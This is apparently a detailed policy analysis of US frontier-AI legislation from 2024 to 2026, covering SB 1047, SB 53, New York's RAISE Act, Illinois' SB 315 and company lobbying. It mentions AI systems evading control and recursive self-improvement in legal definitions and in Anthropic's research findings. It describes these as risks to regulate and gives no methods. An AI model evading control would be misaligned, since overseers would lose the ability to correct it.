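Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; similar harm from a model acting with little human oversight; and other comparably grave harms. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

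The attorney general could sue for penalties and damages, or for an injunction before any harm had happened. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

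The rules for open models caused much of the argument. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people controlled. But the developer could still be liable if someone altered a copy and the original model had materially enabled the harm.

Under SB 1047, a developer would not need a license but would decide for itself whether a risk was reasonable, and would answer in court if it decided badly. In that respect, the bill was less strict than what OpenAI's Altman had asked Congress for and than the compulsory pre-release tests that Anthropic's Amodei had requested.

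### How the companies divided

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported the focus on safety but that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. It argued mainly that federal agencies have the specialists on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states trying to hire the same few people would weaken both federal and state efforts. It also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. It accepted that states could still make rules on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

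Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He slightly overstated the point, since the company objected to state officials enforcing the protocols on weapons. But OpenAI's letter proposed no change of wording, and its arguments would have applied equally to almost any state law on catastrophic risk. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, said they were "disappointed but not surprised", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

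Meta and Google also opposed the bill. Meta objected mainly because of its effect on open models, which Meta gives away and many smaller companies build on. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on similar grounds. Very few startups could spend $100 million on training, but many relied on models from companies that could, and those companies might stop publishing their weights if they feared being sued. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work, but accepted that government had a role in regulating AI.

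Elon Musk, by contrast, wrote on X in late August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. It would have applied to his own company, xAI, which was training models large enough to be covered, as well as to OpenAI, with which he was in a legal dispute.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic took a position between the two. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill "in its current form" but would support it if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require developers to have a safety protocol but not dictate its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this deterrence, as opposed to "pre-harm enforcement".

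Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the version that passed.

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Count the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Before any harm, punish only a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained available for the whole bill |
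| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over its main tasks, and a supervisory board stayed |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop references to perjury | Yes |
| Stop requiring complete test plans before training | Yes: developers would record their tests before release |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million |
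| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Mostly no |

This is the best-documented case so far of a frontier developer changing a legal text. Anthropic made specific requests, the changes followed within a month, and Wiener said that they took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Others wanted some of the same changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, credits startups and larger companies with the removal of the pricing rule. The clause on the quality of a protocol is better evidence of Anthropic's influence because it closely follows the company's proposal.

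Most of the changes weakened the bill. A year after Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests, his company, Anthropic, argued against letting the state set the standard at all. Anthropic said the science was too young. Its own safety policy had proved full of ambiguities when first applied to a product, and a legislature that fixed the details too early might lock in poor practices. Anthropic gave this explanation in its July letter, so Amodei did not invent it for his 2026 essay.

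On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and it still worried about injunctions and vague rules for auditors. Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though newspapers often described the letter as support.

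Amodei partly agreed with OpenAI about the federal government's role. He accepted that it might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time, since models might be open to serious misuse in as little as one to three years.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress from California had already urged Newsom to veto it. Some of them acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

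Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

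OpenAI got the result it wanted from Newsom, but he rejected its main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. His preference for rules based on use was closer to what Google and Microsoft had argued in Brussels.

Newsom's veto message may leave out some of his reasons, since he is an ambitious politician and was writing for the public. He opens it by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier in September, he had said at a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Meta and the investors shared that concern. Their lobbying, the letters from members of Congress in his own party and his own doubts all favored a veto, and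 the public record doesn't show how much each influenced him. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

### Did the companies pursue the alternatives they named?

A company can consistently want regulation and oppose a particular bill. The argument for federal rules is also serious, since a state cannot easily obtain classified information about weapons, and fifty different standards would be a nuisance for developers and regulators. The important question is whether the companies then worked for the better law they said they preferred.

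OpenAI's letter named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. One would have written the new US AI Safety Institute into law. The other two would have given researchers access to computing power and funded AI education. OpenAI called them examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but none would have required a developer to write a safety protocol, pass a test or accept liability. All three lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. OpenAI had supported the alternatives it named, but they would not have replaced SB 1047 even if they had passed. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This would have addressed the patchwork of state laws while still leaving developers without binding federal rules.

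Anthropic had doubted that Congress would act in time, and it did not. This weakens OpenAI's case for federal over state law in practice, whatever its merits in principle. When the likely alternative to a state law is no law, opposing the state law in favour of a federal one in effect means choosing the status quo, at least for a while.

The federal argument also doesn't explain OpenAI's objections in Brussels, since the AI Act set one standard for 27 countries and so addressed the kind of patchwork the company complained about in California. Its objections in Brussels were different and reasonable, and concerned which systems counted as high-risk. But in both places, accepting its objections would have left the company with fewer duties.

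California later adopted part of Anthropic's alternative. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and their work led to SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety protocols, much as Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic had also told Newsom that transparency was not enough by itself, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. Anthropic supported SB 53 even though the bill has no such liability clause.

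## How did the transparency laws of 2025 and 2026 come about?

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". Anthropic cited how quickly models were improving. The best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year, and the best score on hard science questions had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, a few points below human experts. Anthropic acknowledged that a frontier model still gave people relatively little dangerous help beyond what they could get from existing software and the internet. It based the deadline on its 2023 forecast of serious risks within two to three years.

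Anthropic asked for laws that would require developers to publish safety policies like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It wanted a way to verify what developers said and, as it had told Newsom in August, an incentive for them to write good policies. It also wanted the rules to be simple and narrow. It preferred a federal law but would accept state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

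The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026. By then, in the United States:

- Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and federal staff could test a model before release only if its developer agreed.
- President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- California's SB 53 had been in force since 1 January. No other state had a comparable law in force.
- New York had enacted its RAISE Act, but the law would not take effect until January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
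- Illinois legislators were still working on their bills.

Almost any measure counts as "action", so comparing the laws with Anthropic's requests is a better test than checking whether governments acted by the date. California had done perhaps half of what Anthropic asked for, and Congress had done none of it. California required developers to publish policies and evaluations, and banned false statements about them. But it dropped a plan for independent audits, so outsiders could verify little, and it gave developers no strong reason to write a demanding policy.

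### OpenAI asks for relief from state laws

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI replied in March, offering to cooperate voluntarily in exchange for relief from state laws. It argued that complying with the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures would hold American companies back in their competition with China. Google also asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for federal testing and tighter controls on chip exports, but not for relief from state laws.

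On 8 May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get the government's approval before releasing a model. Two years earlier he had asked senators for an agency that could refuse to license one. The committee's chair, the Republican Ted Cruz, asked whether Altman would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state rules. Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great.

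Altman had originally wanted licences for future models much more capable than GPT-4. By 2025 such models were nearer, so on his original reasoning the case for licensing should have become stronger. In his defence, the competition also looked closer than it had in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that rivalled some of the best American ones.

### The ten-year moratorium

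Days after the hearing, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, including those already passed. The House approved the bill on 22 May by one vote. Because Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

Amodei criticized the plan in the New York Times on 5 June. He called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He argued that if Congress stopped the states from acting and passed nothing itself, the country would have no policy. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and he accepted that such a law could replace state rules. He objected to preemption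 without a federal standard, which was also Anthropic's position in its October statement.

Other opponents of the moratorium had acted earlier. On 16 May, forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop it, and on 3 June, 260 state legislators did the same. Child-safety groups and bereaved parents argued that the moratorium would block laws on chatbots and harmful images. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. In late June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked their party's leaders in Congress to remove the moratorium.

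Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was probably the decisive senator. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children and on the use of people's likenesses. The next day she withdrew her support, saying the compromise would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. She then sponsored an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

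The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost, and some other senators who voted with him had supported it until that night. Their votes show that the plan had failed but are weak evidence of why it failed.

Amodei's article probably mattered less than the governors and Blackburn. It came three weeks after the attorneys general's letter, and the senators who turned against the moratorium spoke mainly about children, artists and states' rights rather than biological weapons or AI systems escaping control. Republican governors also had more influence over Republican senators than an AI executive did. The article did make it harder to claim that the whole industry wanted the moratorium.

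Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. The order also called for a federal law to replace state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court or Congress stopped them. Eight days after the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

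### California's SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The bill first covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In June the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto published their report, and in July Wiener added transparency rules drawn from it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate, which had passed the early version 37 to 0, approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

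The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of a new model;
- send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

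A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. All covered developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

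The table compares the law with Anthropic's policy and with the expert report, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quote it.

| Subject | Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | Developers should disclose risks, safeguards and how the two relate | Large developers publish their thresholds and safeguards, but choose both |
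| New models | Publish the results of safety tests | Disclose tests done before release, including outsiders' tests | Publish summaries, including how far outsiders were involved |
| Outside check | Roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures | Emphasis on independent evaluation | None |
| Incidents | No comparable public scheme | Developers must report, users may | Developers must report, the public may |
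| Staff concerns | Anonymous internal channel | Consider protecting good-faith reports even if no law was broken | Legal protection for safety staff, and an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Who is covered | Anthropic | Caution about thresholds based on company size | Heaviest duties depend on revenue |

All three texts favour disclosure, so their agreement on that point doesn't show who influenced whom. The incident system is better evidence, because its combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public closely follows the experts' report and has no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. The duty to publish a safety protocol was already in SB 1047, before either Anthropic's October statement or the report.

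The best evidence that Anthropic influenced SB 53 is its July 2024 letter about SB 1047, in which the company asked that developers be allowed to write their own protocols, as SB 53 lets them do. In its 2025 letter of support, quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had also given Wiener a strong reason to write a milder bill.

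Other companies influenced the text through their trade groups. Legislators amended it in early September "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed protections for contractors who report risks and narrowed the definitions of some incidents that developers must report. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury.

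The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. They asked for 60 days to correct violations before being fined, and they objected to any threshold based on revenue. The experts also opposed a revenue threshold, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, were still asking for changes when the committee met on 11 September.

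OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed the bill. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a clause that lets the state's emergency office accept federal rules in place of some of California's, but only if they are at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed the clause as a path towards a federal approach. The clause partly matches the company's request, though there is no public evidence that the request led to it.

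Documents about Wiener's contacts with the industry might settle such questions, but San Francisco Public Press reports that he did not respond to a request for them and that legislative officials declined to release them. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, but no public document shows what wording it asked for or got.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, led the effort. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report a theft of model weights even if no one was hurt. The state could have fined them up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

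In New York, the governor can ask for changes to a bill as a condition of signing it. Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a text nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some stronger provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and describe in detail how they handle risks, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write and enforce rules. But the agreement dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the fines by 90%, to the $1 million and $3 million that Illinois would also adopt. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

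Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and he named Andreessen Horowitz. He said outside groups had paid for advertisements and text messages claiming that the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who backed a political committee that campaigned against Bores. Gounardes said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view".

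New York's case also suggests that public support does not fully determine the content of a law. In polls, 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported it. That support may have made it harder for Hochul to veto the bill, but the bill still lost its strongest provisions. Companies have the resources to follow details such as the definition of a safety incident, which few voters do.

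### Illinois' SB 315 and annual audits

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was supporting state laws. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. This position differs from the company's argument against SB 1047 but makes commercial sense, because a third state with nearly the same rules costs a developer little and weakens the case for stricter ones.

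OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about liability. OpenAI supported transparency laws, but it also supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion of damage. The protection would have applied only to developers that published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the proposal a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

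SB 315, which both companies supported, closely follows the California and New York laws but also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The other duties are similar to those in New York, with incident reports due within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start on 1 January 2028.

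TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the delay gives auditors time to develop methods, and that their task is modest because they will only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, not judge whether its models are safe. This answers much of TechNet's objection, but the narrow scope is also the audit's main weakness. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told WTTW News in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky.

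The audit may even encourage developers to make vague promises, because it is almost impossible to fail an audit on a promise to consider outside advice "as appropriate", unlike a promise to run a particular test before every release. The NYU centre found similarly loose wording in frameworks that several developers had already published.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 California dealt with the auditors themselves in SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. The original bill would also have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same month, began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to set rules for their conduct.

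SB 813 resembles part of Amodei's June 2026 proposal, in which government would authorise and inspect private organisations that evaluate models. But McNerney introduced the bill sixteen months before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot be its source. A register of auditors would also partly answer TechNet's complaint in Illinois that nobody had certified the people who would do the work.

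### Did Anthropic help to pass the laws?

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026, "helping to pass" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The evidence that it helped varies a good deal among the three.

In California, Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill. It announced its support on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments and less than a week before the final vote. That was too late to affect those amendments, but it may have helped persuade wavering legislators or Newsom. In his statement for the Senate analysis, Wiener credits the governor's experts and names no company. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. Amodei's claim is plausible here if "helping" means adding a useful endorsement.

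The case that Anthropic's support helped pass these laws is weakest in New York. After legislators passed RAISE in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had no official position, but he criticised the bill as too broad and worried that large fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Hochul signed it. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, describe resistance from the industry in their published accounts of the negotiations and do not mention help from Anthropic. Anthropic may have helped in private, but the bill had already passed both chambers without its endorsement.

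Illinois offers better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both hired lobbyists there and joined the negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). Anthropic also supported a stricter House bill that would have required child-protection plans for chatbots. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of that bill, but switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. She did not say whose they were. Later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, Capitol News Illinois reports. They clarified, among other things, who could serve as an auditor.

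At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the risks were real, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too dangerous to release to the public. He was using a developer's warning to justify the law, along with two incidents unrelated to that warning. Edly-Allen and Pritzker put more emphasis on Congress's failure to act. The House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it, so Anthropic's support probably did not decide the result, though opposition from both large developers might have narrowed the margins.

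### Do the laws require anything new?

SB 53 mostly required the most careful developers to keep doing what they already did. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill's sponsors called its burdens on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Both were trying to reassure legislators, so they had a reason to play down the burdens.

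Companies' safety reporting was less uniform than Anthropic suggested. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the safety report weeks later. In July xAI released Grok 4 without one. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk summary by the time it releases a new frontier model, so the law would prohibit both practices if the company met the revenue threshold.

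Some duties were new even to companies that already published safety reports. They now have to report critical incidents to the state, send the state confidential summaries about their internal models, and avoid punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks to officials. They can also be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks, which were previously only promises. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity from a case may deter companies more than the fine.

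SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would push companies to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 makes such cuts harder to hide, but a company can still make them if it discloses them.

The Illinois audit is the largest new obligation, but even it resembles a promise in Anthropic's 2025 policy to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed its own procedures. California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea during negotiations.

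## What did the warnings of 2026 say, and what did they propose?

While state legislators passed transparency laws, the companies asked for increasingly strict rules. In January 2026 Anthropic still mainly wanted developers to disclose more, but by the end of November Amodei wanted government to be able to stop a company from training a model. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025, but by September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory rules. Both companies gave the same main reason, that AI had begun to speed up AI development.

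In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses biological weapons, AI systems that act on their own, governments that use AI to repress people, and job losses that might last longer than those from earlier technologies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, called it a thorough essay on the major risks. Most of Amodei's claims are about danger, and Anthropic had not yet asked for laws to match them.

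### Evidence that AI is helping to build AI

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Favaro and Clark thought this had not happened yet and might never happen, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

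They supported the claim with Anthropic's internal figures. In May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also gives every new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

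Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the question and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

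Deciding what to work on seems harder to automate. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had scored 51%. Choosing only moments when the researcher had erred favored the models. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

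All this evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and in some tests Claude also judged the results. It is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon do the research alone. Favaro and Clark thought the most likely future was that people would continue to set the direction while AI did most of the other work.

Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not call for a pause. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This would require developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Nobody had built a way to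 check, so Anthropic's conditional promise did not require it to slow down at the time. The company said it would work on a way to check.

According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the following months. OpenAI had written in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share what they knew about it.

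### OpenAI's test without a veto

On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The company expected recursive self-improvement to create "governance challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to address". Khan (2026) went through the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

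OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois legislation into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism". States could still make their own rules on subjects such as child protection and energy. Developers would hire an outside auditor every year, as in Illinois, and assessors certified by the government would periodically measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

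The main addition was a compulsory test. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

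Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of letting the model through. She also points out that neither publishing the findings nor suing the developer would undo a catastrophe. But she accepts a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and the public. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, would keep the system from becoming a licensing regime.

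Khan's other main worry is that state laws might disappear years before the federal system works. Congress could override them immediately, but nobody yet knows how to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and there are few qualified auditors. OpenAI said that Congress should override state laws with the federal framework "in place", but a bill would have to specify whether that means Congress has passed the law or CAISI is ready to apply it.

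In its blueprint, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from lawsuits. This is compatible with its support for Illinois' SB 3444, which would have protected only developers that met certain conditions, so the blueprint doesn't make clear how much protection OpenAI wanted.

### Anthropic's aviation model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a stricter framework together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, and cited Mythos Preview as the main evidence. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration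 (FAA), with mandatory tests and the power for government to block or reverse a release.

The details are in the framework by Anthropic (2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would catch a well-funded developer with few customers, which could escape the heaviest duties under California's law. Covered developers would test their models for four risks:

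- biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and publish a review of whether the developer had judged the risks correctly. This review would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a company has followed the rules, including its own framework.

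Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model. It offered governments a range of options and said they could start with a lighter one. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy new models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to go to court for each of these measures. The legislature could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could then intervene only if the developer had skipped a required step, the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

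Under that last restriction, much would depend on an evaluator the developer had chosen. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggested that officials rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to developers at random.

The comparison with aviation is also loose, because the FAA certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and Anthropic did not call for a similar approval requirement.

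Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strict as the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted Congress to override only state rules on the specific tasks the federal law took over, and developers that obeyed the federal law could still be sued. The framework gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a federal law that matched the framework could weaken both states' requirements. But the framework is stricter than existing law on stolen model weights, because developers would have to report any theft, whether or not anyone was hurt.

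### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Until then, the companies had mostly asked governments to move faster. Pacing would instead narrow the gap between AI and its oversight by slowing AI development.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then published an essay called *An Alien Mind*, which Amodei cites for his claim that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI was more cautious in its policy statement of 9 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that the company said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, although AI already sped up parts of the work. The disagreement is mostly about what the term means, because Amodei used it for any growing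 contribution by AI to its own development, while OpenAI was referring to the extreme case in which people are no longer needed.

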